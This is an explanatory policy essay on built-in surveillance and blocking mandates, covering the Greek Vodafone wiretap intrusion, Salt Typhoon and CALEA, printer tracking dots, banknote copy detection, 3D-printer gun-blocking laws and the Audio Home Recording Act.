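The best-documented misuse of a built-in wiretap function happened in Greece. Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders installed software in switches belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. For about seven months, the software copied the calls of roughly 100 people to other mobile phones, where the intruders could listen and probably record. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis, his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, journalists, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

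The intruders used the interception software that Ericsson had already put in the switches, so they did not have to write their own wiretapping system. They started the software directly rather than through the management program, so no record appeared where staff might see it. Vodafone had not bought the management program. The interception software had arrived in early 2003 as part of a general upgrade, more than two years before the Greek decree on lawful interception procedures took effect. Vodafone therefore had no normal way of using the wiretap function, and no list of authorised wiretaps to compare with what the switches were doing.

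The operation came to light by accident, after a switch began reporting undelivered text messages in January 2005. Ericsson investigated and found the unauthorised software in March. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal the day after technicians isolated it, which probably warned the intruders. The company also lost some important logs. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Nobody had publicly established who was responsible when Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007.

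Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that two American security researchers, Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, took the case as evidence that interception functions invite abuse. Bellovin also stressed record-keeping and procedure, both of which Spinellis found severely lacking at Vodafone. A defender of lawful interception could fairly say that better audits might have caught the intruders. People able to rewrite a switch's software undetected might also have managed to copy calls without Ericsson's built-in function, but it saved them a good deal of work.

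### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese government-backed hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone and broadband networks. They breached at least nine companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. The hackers obtained records of whom people had called, when, for how long and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, among them Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

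In November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency, issued a joint statement describing a "broad and significant" espionage campaign. The data hackers took from carriers' networks included information covered by law enforcement requests under court orders, according to the text of the statement in MeriTalk. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the hackers also got into the systems that carriers use to carry out such orders. A list of the numbers under surveillance could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has noticed.

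CALEA explains only part of the breach. A senior FBI official told reporters that wiretap systems were one of several targets and that the hackers had "much broader" aims (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). The FBI has an interest in defending lawful interception, but the range of stolen material supports the official's account. Carriers would keep call records for billing even without CALEA.

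American networks also had weaknesses largely unrelated to wiretapping. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 warned of "major structural vulnerabilities", and the agency withheld the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hack, but that is hard to know. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness the report described, an old signalling protocol, for early reconnaissance but not to get in.

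### Who has to secure the network

CALEA clearly requires carriers to control who can start a wiretap, but it is less clear whether they must also protect the rest of the network. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that they must, and that carriers without certain security practices might be breaking the law, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). The commission also proposed that carriers certify every year that they have a plan for managing cybersecurity risks.

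CALEA's wording gives this reading some support. A carrier must make sure that only an employee with legal authority can start an interception, so it has arguably failed in that duty if a hacker can start one. Extending the duty to billing systems and email servers requires a longer argument.

Under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one on 20 November 2025 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. In its notice of the decision, the FCC (2025) called the earlier legal analysis flawed and the proposed requirements ineffective. Carr objected that the ruling had turned a wiretap law into a catch-all cybersecurity statute, TechSpot reported. In announcing the vote, the FCC (2025) said that carriers had shown stronger security after months of talks. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the carriers' trade associations welcomed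 the withdrawal and said that prescriptive rules had made it harder to keep networks safe.

Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, dissented, arguing that the breach had shown how little pressure companies were under to fix their weaknesses. She also maintained that CALEA gives the FCC some authority over security, according to GRC Report's *FCC Backs Away from Earlier Cybersecurity Mandate*.

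Congress has since moved towards voluntary measures. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* on 24 September 2026. It would set up a working group of officials and companies to write best practices for carriers, and independent assessors could certify the companies that chose to adopt them. Warner had criticised the FCC's reversal because voluntary codes carried no penalties, so he seems to have settled for what he thought he could get. For now, carriers must build the wiretap function, but the FCC does not read CALEA as requiring them to secure the whole network around it.

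### Why the mandate lasted

The police use the capability. Blaze cited a federal count of thousands of wiretaps, and the agencies' complaints of 1994 and 2004 show that they had trouble with networks that lacked it. None of this shows how many wiretaps would have failed without CALEA, or how many crimes would have gone unsolved as a result. Critics have a similar problem, because nobody knows how much of the damage in Athens or from Salt Typhoon would have happened anyway. Neither side has strong enough evidence to force a change, which favours the existing law.

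CALEA also did not depend on customers choosing to adopt it, as the Clipper chip had. It applies to every carrier, so none loses business to a competitor whose network the police cannot tap, and the wiretap function is in equipment that customers never see. Carriers fought over the law's cost and extent, but because old equipment was exempt, they could add the function as they replaced their switches, following a standard that their own industry had largely written. By the time the FCC turned to broadband, established telephone companies had more reason to want the mandate applied to their competitors than to oppose it.

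Leaving encryption alone probably helped CALEA most, because software companies, which did so much to defeat key escrow, then lacked the same reason to fight it. At first the concession hindered the police little, since they rarely encountered encryption on a wiretap. It hinders them more when people encrypt their own calls and messages, because the carrier can then deliver only an unreadable copy. After the Salt Typhoon hacks, federal officials advised Americans to encrypt their calls and messages.

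## Identification dots printed by colour laser printers

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots, known as a machine identification code, to every colour page. On some models the code records when the page was printed as well as which machine printed it. Manufacturers have added the dots for more than thirty years, although no statute requiring them has come to light. Telephone companies, by contrast, build in wiretap functions because CALEA requires them.

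The German cryptography blogger Schmeh reports in *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts* that each dot is about a tenth of a millimetre across and about a millimetre from the next. The printer's firmware repeats the pattern about 150 times on an A4 sheet, so an examiner can read it from a scrap of paper. The yellow dots are hard to see on white paper in ordinary light. Under blue light they look black, because the toner absorbs the blue while the paper stays bright. They are also visible under a microscope or in the blue channel of a high-resolution scan.

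### Reading a Xerox grid

In 2005, a team led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded the dots from Xerox's DocuColor printers. Supporters sent in test pages, researchers printed more at copy shops, and a volunteer noticed that the dots formed binary numbers.

EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. The top row and the leftmost column are used only to detect errors. In the other columns, the seven lower rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a column's value is the sum of the rows where it has a dot.

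*Machine identification codes of color laser printers* (Arora, Sarin and Puri, 2025) reports that column 2 gives the minute and column 5 the hour. Columns 11 to 14 give the printer's serial number, two digits per column, starting with the last two. Other columns give the date, and about four are usually unused. The table shows a minute column from a print that Arora and her colleagues examined, and three columns of EFF's sample serial number, 00654321. It omits column 14, which would have the value 00.

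| Row | Column 2 (minute) | Column 13 (serial) | Column 12 (serial) | Column 11 (serial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | dot | dot | dot | |
| 64 | | dot | | |
| 32 | dot | | dot | |
| 16 | dot | | | dot |
| 8 | | | dot | |
| 4 | dot | | | dot |
| 2 | dot | | dot | |
| 1 | | dot | dot | dot |
| Value | 54 | 65 | 43 | 21 |

The parity row makes the number of dots in every column odd. The minute column needs four dots to make 54, so the printer adds a fifth at the top. The leftmost column does the same for each row below the top one. If a smudge hid the minute column's dot in the row worth 4, the examiner would read 50 instead of 54, but that column and that row would each have an even number of dots, so the mistake must be where they cross. If two dots in one column are missing, the column's total is odd again and the check cannot locate the error, but the examiner can turn to another copy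 of the grid on the same page.

### Other codes and how common they are

Other manufacturers use different patterns. Richter, Escher and colleagues studied 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers for *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). Sophos News (2018) reported that they found four pattern formats. TU Dresden's announcement, *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), describes the dots as present in "almost all color prints" but does not give the number of prints with codes. Part of the sample came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so the sample is not a good guide to printers now on sale.

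The Dresden researchers also published software that reads the codes and can mask them, but it does not work on every machine. *Revealing Traces in printouts and scans* (2022), by dys2p, who run a shop in Leipzig with a public copier, says the software reported success on a page from the shop's Canon but left the code readable.

That Canon prints 18 dots in a slanted pattern that stays the same whatever the date or time. It adds them to colour pages and apparently not to pages in black only. The shop also checked 200 documents it had received from companies, associations and public bodies, mostly between 2020 and 2023. It found codes on 32, but most of the documents were black and white. Of the 48 with some colour, 29 had a code, and some of the rest probably came from inkjet printers, which are not known to add one.

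A page may be traceable even if no dots are found on it. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* records none on the Oki and Samsung models EFF tested, but warns that a printer may mark its pages in some other way. Seth Schoen, who helped decode the dots, told Quartz that some manufacturers had moved to a second generation of codes that EFF could not detect.

Forensic examiners value the dots because they can distinguish two printers of the same model, which methods based on print texture or wear often cannot. For *The determination of identity and uniqueness of color laser printouts*, Salim and Abdalla (2019) collected 400 prints from 93 Ricoh machines in Egypt between 2014 and 2018. Every machine had its own pattern, which did not change over days, months or years, so Salim and Abdalla concluded that it recorded the serial number and model but not the time. They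 report 100 per cent accuracy, but they knew the source of each print and do not describe a blind test. The figure therefore shows that the patterns were consistent rather than how often an examiner would identify the right printer in a real case.

Arora and colleagues examined 96 prints from the Delhi area, half from Xerox printers and half from HP. They found repeating dots on both brands but could read only the Xerox code. They call their method dependable without giving an error rate, and in one passage they put the hour in column 4 instead of column 5.

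### How the dots came about

In the 1980s colour copiers became good enough to make passable banknotes, and governments worried about counterfeiting. Peter Crean, a retired Xerox researcher, said in Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (2017) that Fuji-Xerox, Xerox's joint venture in Japan, began adding the dots in the mid-1980s. Xerox went along with it "because the machines came with it", and other manufacturers developed their own versions.

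EFF requested government papers from ten US agencies and in December 2008 received a set from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes. The papers show that in January 1993 the central banks of a group of rich countries set up a committee on counterfeiting with colour copiers. Its chairman, Armand (1995), told Alan Greenspan, the head of the US Federal Reserve, that the Japanese manufacturers' association had "voluntarily developed" a system for tracing the copier used to forge a note. The system was already in use. The association's members made all the world's colour copiers at the time, so the central banks needed to deal with only one organisation.

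The manufacturers had reasons to volunteer. According to the same papers, the committee thought governments might one day need laws to keep out copiers without adequate protection against counterfeiting, and it had asked experts to study the legal issues. Crean said that some countries would have refused the machines unless assured that police could trace a counterfeiter, and that the United States might have blocked imports from Japan. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on the released papers, suggests that the industry accepted the dots to avoid something worse. That is plausible, although by 1995 the tracing system was no longer in dispute. The committee was then pressing the manufacturers over a separate feature, a second way for copiers to recognise banknotes and refuse to copy them.

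Xerox told German buyers of one DocuColor model in a brochure that its identification and banknote recognition systems followed "the requirements of numerous governments", but did not name a law. A 1998 US government solicitation to businesses included the requirement that "any color printer must include a tracing system", according to an Associated Press report quoted in the blog post *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* (2004). But a solicitation binds only the companies that take the contract. Quartz found no US law or regulation that requires the dots. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, adds that no law stops manufacturers from dropping them or letting customers opt out.

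The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. EFF suspects that a secret agreement covers all the major manufacturers, but says it does not know. The evidence therefore supports an informal arrangement backed by some threat of regulation.

### From a forged note to a customer

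The manufacturers' association gave police software called Bitmap, which ran on an ordinary PC with a scanner. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, an investigator scanned a forged note, and the program identified the company that had made the copier. The investigator then asked that company's designated contact to identify the machine. *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), by the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that Dutch police traced printers through the chain of sellers.

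In 1997 the association decided to start charging for the software. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) passed the terms to the Secret Service: 500,000 yen per country for the new version and 200,000 yen for each later upgrade. Only a central bank or national police headquarters could order a copy, and the association planned to confirm each buyer's identity through the committee's secretary or the country's embassy. It expected to supply 30 countries eventually and budgeted 29 million yen over six years, about a quarter of a million dollars at the time. This was a small sum for an international tracing system, though it covered only the decoding service, not the work of putting dots into each model.

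Some companies may have been slow to help. In June 1998 the committee reminded its members to report any trouble getting information from individual manufacturers, according to minutes that the Bank for International Settlements (1998) circulated.

The public learned of the system in the autumn of 2004. Canon received a German Big Brother Award, a mock prize for invading privacy, and Dutch police admitted using the codes. In November, PCWorld published an interview with Crean that Xerox's publicity staff had arranged, apparently because they thought readers would enjoy reading about a clever security feature. The article caused an uproar among privacy advocates. A year later, EFF published a web page that let anyone decode a DocuColor print, although Xerox had said that only the Secret Service could read its code.

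### What investigators have done with the dots

Police have used the codes against counterfeiters. Stone (1998), an official at the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, reported that the tracing system had helped a number of police forces solve crimes or convict counterfeiters. Stone gave no number of cases, so it is unclear how much counterfeiting the dots prevented or how many of the culprits police would have caught without them.

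European police also used the codes to trace documents other than forged money. By 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more of these requests than requests about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. The Secret Service said it used the codes only in criminal counterfeiting cases, but EFF pointed out that no law required this. Investigators can sometimes use the codes without the manufacturer's help. Schoen noted that if a signed letter and an anonymous one have the same code, they came from the same printer (Fox News' *Secret tracking codes found in laser printers*).

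The dots' role in the best-known case is much less certain. In June 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, published a top-secret NSA report, and the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a 25-year-old NSA contractor, for leaking it. Researchers found yellow dots in the published scan and decoded a printer serial number and a time, 6.20 a.m. on 9 May 2017. Many people assumed that the dots had led the FBI to Winner, and TU Dresden's announcement repeats reports that they led to her conviction.

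The FBI's sworn statement gives a different explanation of how investigators identified Winner. The Intercept had shown the government a copy of the report to confirm it was genuine, and creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. An internal audit found that six people had printed it and that only Winner was known to have emailed The Intercept from a work computer. Quartz concluded that investigators probably did not need the dots. They may have checked them anyway, but Winner pleaded guilty in 2018, so no trial tested the evidence.

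Schmeh lists three other people whom the code "presumably" helped to convict: an arsonist in Berlin, a militant Islamist and a sender of threatening letters. This is supposition too, because police rarely explain how they traced a document.

Private individuals now read the codes as well. In January 2025, collectors decoded the dots on Pokémon cards that sellers had presented as prototypes from 1995 and 1996, and found printing dates from 2024.

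### The privacy objection

A code that identifies a counterfeiter's printer can also identify the printer used for a political leaflet or a leaked document. Satu Hassi, a Finnish Green member of the European Parliament, raised the issue with the European Commission in 2007. The justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, replied that the technology might violate European human rights guarantees, according to The Register's *Secret printer ID codes may breach EU privacy laws* (2008). His reply was an opinion and did not require manufacturers to do anything.

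More than a decade later, the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein asked Canon about the dots. According to dys2p, Canon cited a voluntary commitment by the printer industry and cooperation with law enforcement, and said a confidentiality agreement prevented it from giving more detail. The authority objected that neither Canon's website nor the copier's manual mentioned the dots. An office that prints a confidential letter in colour may therefore add information to the page without knowing it.

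### Why the dots have lasted

The dots have survived partly because owners can still print whatever they want and the marks are too faint to spoil the page. Buyers comparing printers have little reason to ask about them. Xerox told its sales staff not to bring up the feature but to confirm it if a customer asked.

Publicity weakened the dots less than it would have weakened a control that depends on secrecy. After EFF broke the DocuColor code, printers kept adding the dots, and more people could read them. Anyone who wants to hide the code has to know about it and take steps to hide it on each document, which most people, and probably many criminals, will not do.

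The system was cheap for manufacturers and kept governments from threatening their exports. The dots had been in use for at least a decade by the time the public found out. A company that dropped them would have risked conflict with police and central banks to please the few customers who cared.

The lack of a law probably helped the dots survive too. Carriers and privacy groups could challenge the FCC's wiretap rules in court because the FCC had published them and had to give reasons. Opponents of the dots have no rule to challenge and no statute they could lobby to repeal. They could still campaign for a ban or a duty to tell customers, but they would have to interest legislators in marks that are almost invisible.

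## Machines that refuse to copy banknotes or print gun parts

Printer dots help police trace a forged banknote after somebody has printed it. Central banks have also persuaded manufacturers to make copiers, scanners and image editors that recognise banknotes and block their reproduction. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, which are much harder to recognise than banknotes.

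Banknote designers used to draw fine patterns that came out visibly distorted in a low-resolution copy. The Cambridge researcher Steven Murdoch explains in *Software detection of banknote images* (2006) that this does not work against modern high-resolution equipment. Central banks therefore turned to its manufacturers.

### Five small circles

In *The EURion Constellation*, Markus Kuhn (2002), a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out how colour copiers recognise banknotes. He found that many recent notes carry a pattern of five circles, each a millimetre across and usually yellow but often green or orange. He named the pattern after the constellation Orion, which it resembles, and EUR, the currency code for the euro, according to *Recognizing Banknote Patterns for Protecting Economic Transactions*, a poster from the University of Deusto in Spain. Designers work the circles into the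 artwork. On the £20 note of the time, they were made to look like musical notation, according to a press report quoted by Byng-Maddick (2004) on a cryptography mailing list.

Kuhn explained that a copier can find the pattern in two steps. It first looks for circles in the blue channel of the scan, where yellow ink looks dark. It can do this with a matched filter, which slides a small template of a circle across the image. At each position, the filter multiplies each template value by the value of the pixel beneath it and adds the results. The total is highest where the image looks most like a circle.

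The copier then tests whether any five of the circles it has found form the constellation. It can do this by comparing the distances between them, which stay the same however the note lies on the glass. Many pages contain small circles, but five are unlikely to fall in exactly the right places by chance, so false positives should be rare.

If the copier finds the constellation, it refuses to copy the page. Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* reports that the pattern was both necessary and sufficient to stop the photocopier tested. Five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough, according to *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, a mailing-list post from June 2004. That copier was therefore responding to a "do not copy" mark rather than recognising money, much as a V-chip responds to a programme's rating.

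### The central banks' software

By 2000 a counterfeiter could use a home computer, a scanner and an inkjet printer instead of a copier. That May, the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting by computer, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it. The Deterrence Group grew out of a study group that the same central banks had set up in the early 1990s, Currency News reports. That study group was probably the committee that had dealt with the Japanese copier makers over printer dots.

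The group's Counterfeit Deterrence System is separate from the five circles, although press reports have confused the two. Its main component is a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc. Central banks hide the watermark in small variations in the artwork of their notes, where software can detect it but people normally do not notice it. Manufacturers put the detector in their products, which stop and display a warning when a user tries to reproduce a protected note.

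The central banks did not publish the detection method, so Murdoch investigated it by generating images automatically and recording which ones the software identified as currency. The tests showed that the software did not look for Kuhn's circles, although many people had assumed it did. They also indicated that two image editors contained the same detection code. In slides from May 2004, Murdoch wrote that the code seemed to come from Digimarc, and that even the programmers whose products included it did not know how it worked.

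The group says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the system does not track what people do with their computers, and that independent tests confirmed it does not affect privacy. It therefore raises a narrower objection than printer dots do, since a refusal may annoy the user but nobody else learns of it.

### Photoshop users find the detector

Adobe first included the system in Photoshop CS, released in October 2003, without publicizing it. Users noticed it within a few months because the program would not open some pictures of money. In January 2004, Adobe and other companies acknowledged adding the code at the request of a little-known group of central banks, according to a CNET report quoted in Consult Hyperion's *defending cash* (2008).

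In The E-Sylum, a newsletter for coin and banknote collectors, one user described an experiment with Photoshop. The software recognised the new US $20 bill, the 10 and 20 euro notes, the English £20 note and three Canadian notes, but not a $20 bill of the older design. This fits Murdoch's finding that the software detected something particular in the notes, rather than a general resemblance to money.

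The user also objected that the software prohibited more than the law did. US law allows one-sided colour reproductions of banknotes if they are less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the real thing, and a designer might want one for an advertisement or a textbook. The software refused to open the file regardless of how large the reproduction would be. Customers had not been told about this restriction when they bought the software.

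### How the system spread

The central banks gave manufacturers the code for free, a spokeswoman for the Federal Reserve said in Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). She would not say how many companies used it, because of confidentiality agreements. Adobe's spokesman said his company was not the first to use it. Two other image editors, Ulead PhotoImpact and Jasc Paint Shop Pro, also contained it.

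No general legal duty was necessary. A few companies supplied most of the scanners, printers and commercial image editors, so the central banks had few firms to persuade. The firms did not have to develop a detector themselves, and any that refused would have had to explain why it was turning down free help against counterfeiting. Most of their customers had no reason to edit banknotes, and the group says it works with manufacturers to avoid any noticeable effect on performance.

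In February 2004 the European Union was drafting a law to require such measures in all systems, scanners and printers sold in Europe, according to *27 Central Banks Push Anti-Counterfeit Software*, a press-report summary posted by securitas on the technology site Slashdot. No such law seems to have followed. The central banks' group describes adoption as voluntary, and Currency News attributes the system's spread to a series of agreements with manufacturers.

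A compulsory rule would have been awkward for open-source image editors, whose code anyone may read and change, because a project cannot publish all its code and also keep the detector secret. The editors named in the 2004 reports were all commercial products. In December 2004, Murdoch and Laurie discussed the system's implications for open source in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Germany.

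The group has grown from 27 central banks in 2004 to 36 central banks and note printing authorities, according to its page *About CBCDG*. In 2022 it renewed its agreement with Digimarc two years early, extending it to the end of 2029 (Digimarc, 2022). The central banks evidently think the system is worth keeping, but they give no figures on how much counterfeiting it prevents.

It would be hard to measure whether the detectors have reduced counterfeiting. Murdoch wrote in 2006 that small-scale counterfeiting had increased as cheap equipment improved, but it might have increased faster without the detectors. Central banks add other security features when they redesign their notes, so a fall in forgeries would not show which feature had worked. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that society's overall losses from counterfeiting are generally limited, and that the people and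 businesses who receive forged notes suffer most.

### Washington's proposal for 3D printers

A 3D printer builds a solid object from a digital design, usually one thin layer at a time. The number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some cost only a few hundred dollars, according to an Associated Press report by David Lieb (2026). They can make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts, as well as guns without serial numbers, which police find hard to trace.

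In January 2026 legislators in Washington State introduced *House Bill 2321* (2026), which set out how a printer might refuse such a job. A design normally passes through a program called a slicer, which divides the shape into layers and produces geometric code, the list of movements for the printer to follow. The bill described three places to put a detector:

- In the printer's firmware, which would check the geometric code before printing.
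- In a single slicer, which would check the shape before producing any code. The printer would accept code from no other program.
- In several approved slicers, each of which would have to prove its identity to the printer, for example with a digital watermark.

A detector in the printer's firmware could let owners choose their own slicer, but it would have to determine from a list of movements what object they would produce. A detector in the slicer can examine the shape directly, but the printer then has to reject every unapproved program, including those that have nothing to do with guns.

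The bill required detectors to reject gun parts "with a high degree of reliability" and to withstand a user with significant technical skill. The state attorney general would have kept a database of gun designs, and detectors would have had to recognise modified versions of known files as well as exact copies. From July 2027 manufacturers would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that their printers complied. A company that broke the rule would have committed a felony and faced a fine of up to $15,000.

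The legislature sent the bill to a committee on 12 January and took no further action on it, according to the official history, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* (2026). The session ended on 12 March. Legislators passed a different bill, HB 2320, which the governor signed on 24 March. *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, from the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, says that whether this law applies depends on what people intend to make, and that it does not notably affect normal use of the machines. NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, calls the law a 3D-printing ban.

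### New York's conditional ban

A 2025 New York bill, *Assembly Bill A2228*, would have required background checks for people buying 3D printers. The state instead chose to regulate the printers themselves, as part of a budget that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 May 2026, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety* (2026).

One of the resulting statutes, *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), will forbid anyone in New York to sell or deliver a 3D printer that lacks blocking technology. The attorney general can go to court to stop illegal sales, and members of the gun industry face a $5,000 penalty for each product they sell unlawfully. A buyer with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unblocked printer.

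The companion statute, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines blocking technology as measures that stop every print job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Its definition of a printer includes machines that cut material away under computer control, so it also covers some milling machines.

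The ban has not started. State agencies had 90 days to convene a working group of experts, which then has a year to recommend standards. The state has nine months after that to write rules, and the ban takes effect a year later. If every step takes the full time allowed, sales will be restricted from about mid-2029. If the working group decides that blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group decides that it is.

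Hochul's announcement, reproduced in *New York to require 3D printers to be equipped with filter software*, called the block "basic technology", but legislators were evidently less sure. NRA-ILA (2026) objected that legislators had put a divisive measure into an all-or-nothing budget bill, which made it harder to vote against.

### How California weakened its bill

California's AB 2047, which the gun-control group Everytown sponsored, was much stricter when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2026. The state Department of Justice would have certified detection algorithms and published a list of approved printers, and nobody could have sold an unlisted printer from March 2029. Disabling a block to make guns would have been a crime. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) summarises the bill's successive versions. Legislators first dropped state certification of the algorithms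 and then, in August, removed the list, the new crime and the fixed dates. They also removed the ban on sales, but restored a conditional version before the final vote.

The Assembly approved the final version by 60 votes to 18 on 31 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the ban on sales cannot begin until ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard for blocking technology that shows the technology is feasible. The Department of Justice must start checking for such a standard by July 2027 and check every three months after that. Once it finds a suitable one, it has two years to publish its own requirements, and the ban begins a year after they are published.

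If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never take effect. If it publishes one just before that date, the ban might not begin until 2032.

Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, both report that existing machines are exempt. Owners can keep the printers they have, but the ban seems broad enough to cover selling a used one. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, thought the outcome seemed to satisfy all parties. That may be because each side could expect ASTM to prove it right.

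### The case for blocking and the makers' doubts

Supporters want to prevent people who cannot legally buy a gun, such as children and convicted felons, from printing one at home. Bauer-Kahan said that a 3D-printed gun has no serial number or paper trail, and that the law would stop these weapons "at the source", according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026). Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, called New York's measure a potential "game changer" in ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). Eleven states already generally prohibit 3D-printed guns, but police may not discover an illegal one until someone uses it.

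The number of 3D-printed guns is uncertain. American police reported to federal authorities that they recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. People also assemble such guns from kits, and the Justice Department report that Lieb cites for these figures does not say how many were printed.

Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the trade group supported the legislation in New York and California, but added, "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to find other ways to make guns and considers the laws more of a political statement. A trade group risks little by supporting a ban that it does not expect to work, particularly if opposing it would look like indifference to gun crime.

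The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had helped decode printer dots, opposes the laws. It argues that shops and people selling used printers in New York might face liability for out-of-date machines, and that some shops might stop stocking them. EFF representative Rory Mir told Lieb that sending designs to an online service for checking would put private and commercially valuable work at risk. Fabbaloo adds that some manufacturers are legally required to work offline because their designs are sensitive, so they could not use a printer that needed an online check before each job.

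### Finding a mark and recognising a shape

A banknote detector has an easier task because central banks design the notes. They can choose a mark that computers find easily and that seldom occurs elsewhere, and print it on every note. The engineering paper *Detection and Deterrence of Counterfeiting of Valuable Documents* (2004) proposed combining simple changes to banknotes with possible changes to the equipment that reproduces them.

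Gun parts carry no such mark, and their designers have no reason to add one, so the detector has to judge by shape alone. Many gun parts resemble harmless objects. A gun barrel is a tube, as Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) points out, so the difference between a barrel and a harmless tube may lie in what the owner intends to do with it. Mir gives the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that looks like a part for turning a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

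Software can still plausibly recognise a well-known gun design that somebody has copied from the internet. Physna, an Ohio company, sells software that searches for objects by their geometry. One of its employees told Lieb that the method was mature and ready for this use, though Physna would profit if the states agreed. New York plans to help by building a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and sharing it with printer manufacturers.

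The harder decision is how closely a new design must resemble a gun part before the printer refuses it. Requiring a closer match blocks fewer harmless objects but misses more gun parts. If each of the world's 3 million 3D printers did one job a week, and detectors wrongly blocked one harmless job in a thousand, they would block about 3,000 harmless jobs every week. A photocopier's owner might never have a harmless job blocked, but it could happen regularly to someone who designs pipe fittings or tool handles.

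The gun library will also always be somewhat out of date, because the state can add a new design only after somebody has published it or the police have seized a gun made from it. Central banks, by contrast, can mark a new banknote before they issue it.

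## Copy protection in recorders, computers and television receivers

Just as central banks mark their notes so that copiers can recognise them, record companies, film studios and broadcasters have added codes to recordings and signals to indicate whether copying is allowed. These codes work only if machines are designed to follow them, and a company that sells recorders has little to gain from restricting what they can record. American copyright owners therefore asked the government to require manufacturers to make their machines follow the codes. They won two narrow mandates in the 1990s but failed to get a much wider one in 2002. They then obtained an FCC rule for television receivers, but a court struck it down eight weeks before it was due to take effect.

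### Two mandates that passed

When digital tape recorders arrived, record companies feared that people would make long chains of copies without the loss of quality that occurs each time a cassette is copied. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, prohibits importing, making or distributing a digital audio recorder that lacks the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent.

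Under this system, two pieces of information travel with the music: whether anybody claims copyright in it, and whether the source is an original or already a copy. The recorder reads both and responds in one of three ways:

| Source | What the recorder does | How it marks the new copy |
|---|---|---|
| No copyright claimed | Copies it | No copyright claimed |
| Copyright claimed, original | Copies it | Copyright claimed, already a copy |
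| Copyright claimed, already a copy | Refuses | |

The owner of a CD could make any number of digital tapes from it, but nobody could make digital copies of those tapes. People could still copy the tapes through an analogue cable, with some loss of quality.

The act required manufacturers to pay 2 per cent of a recorder's wholesale price, and 3 per cent of the price of blank media, into funds for copyright owners and performers. In exchange, it barred copyright suits over the sale of the recorders and over consumers' non-commercial use of them to copy music.

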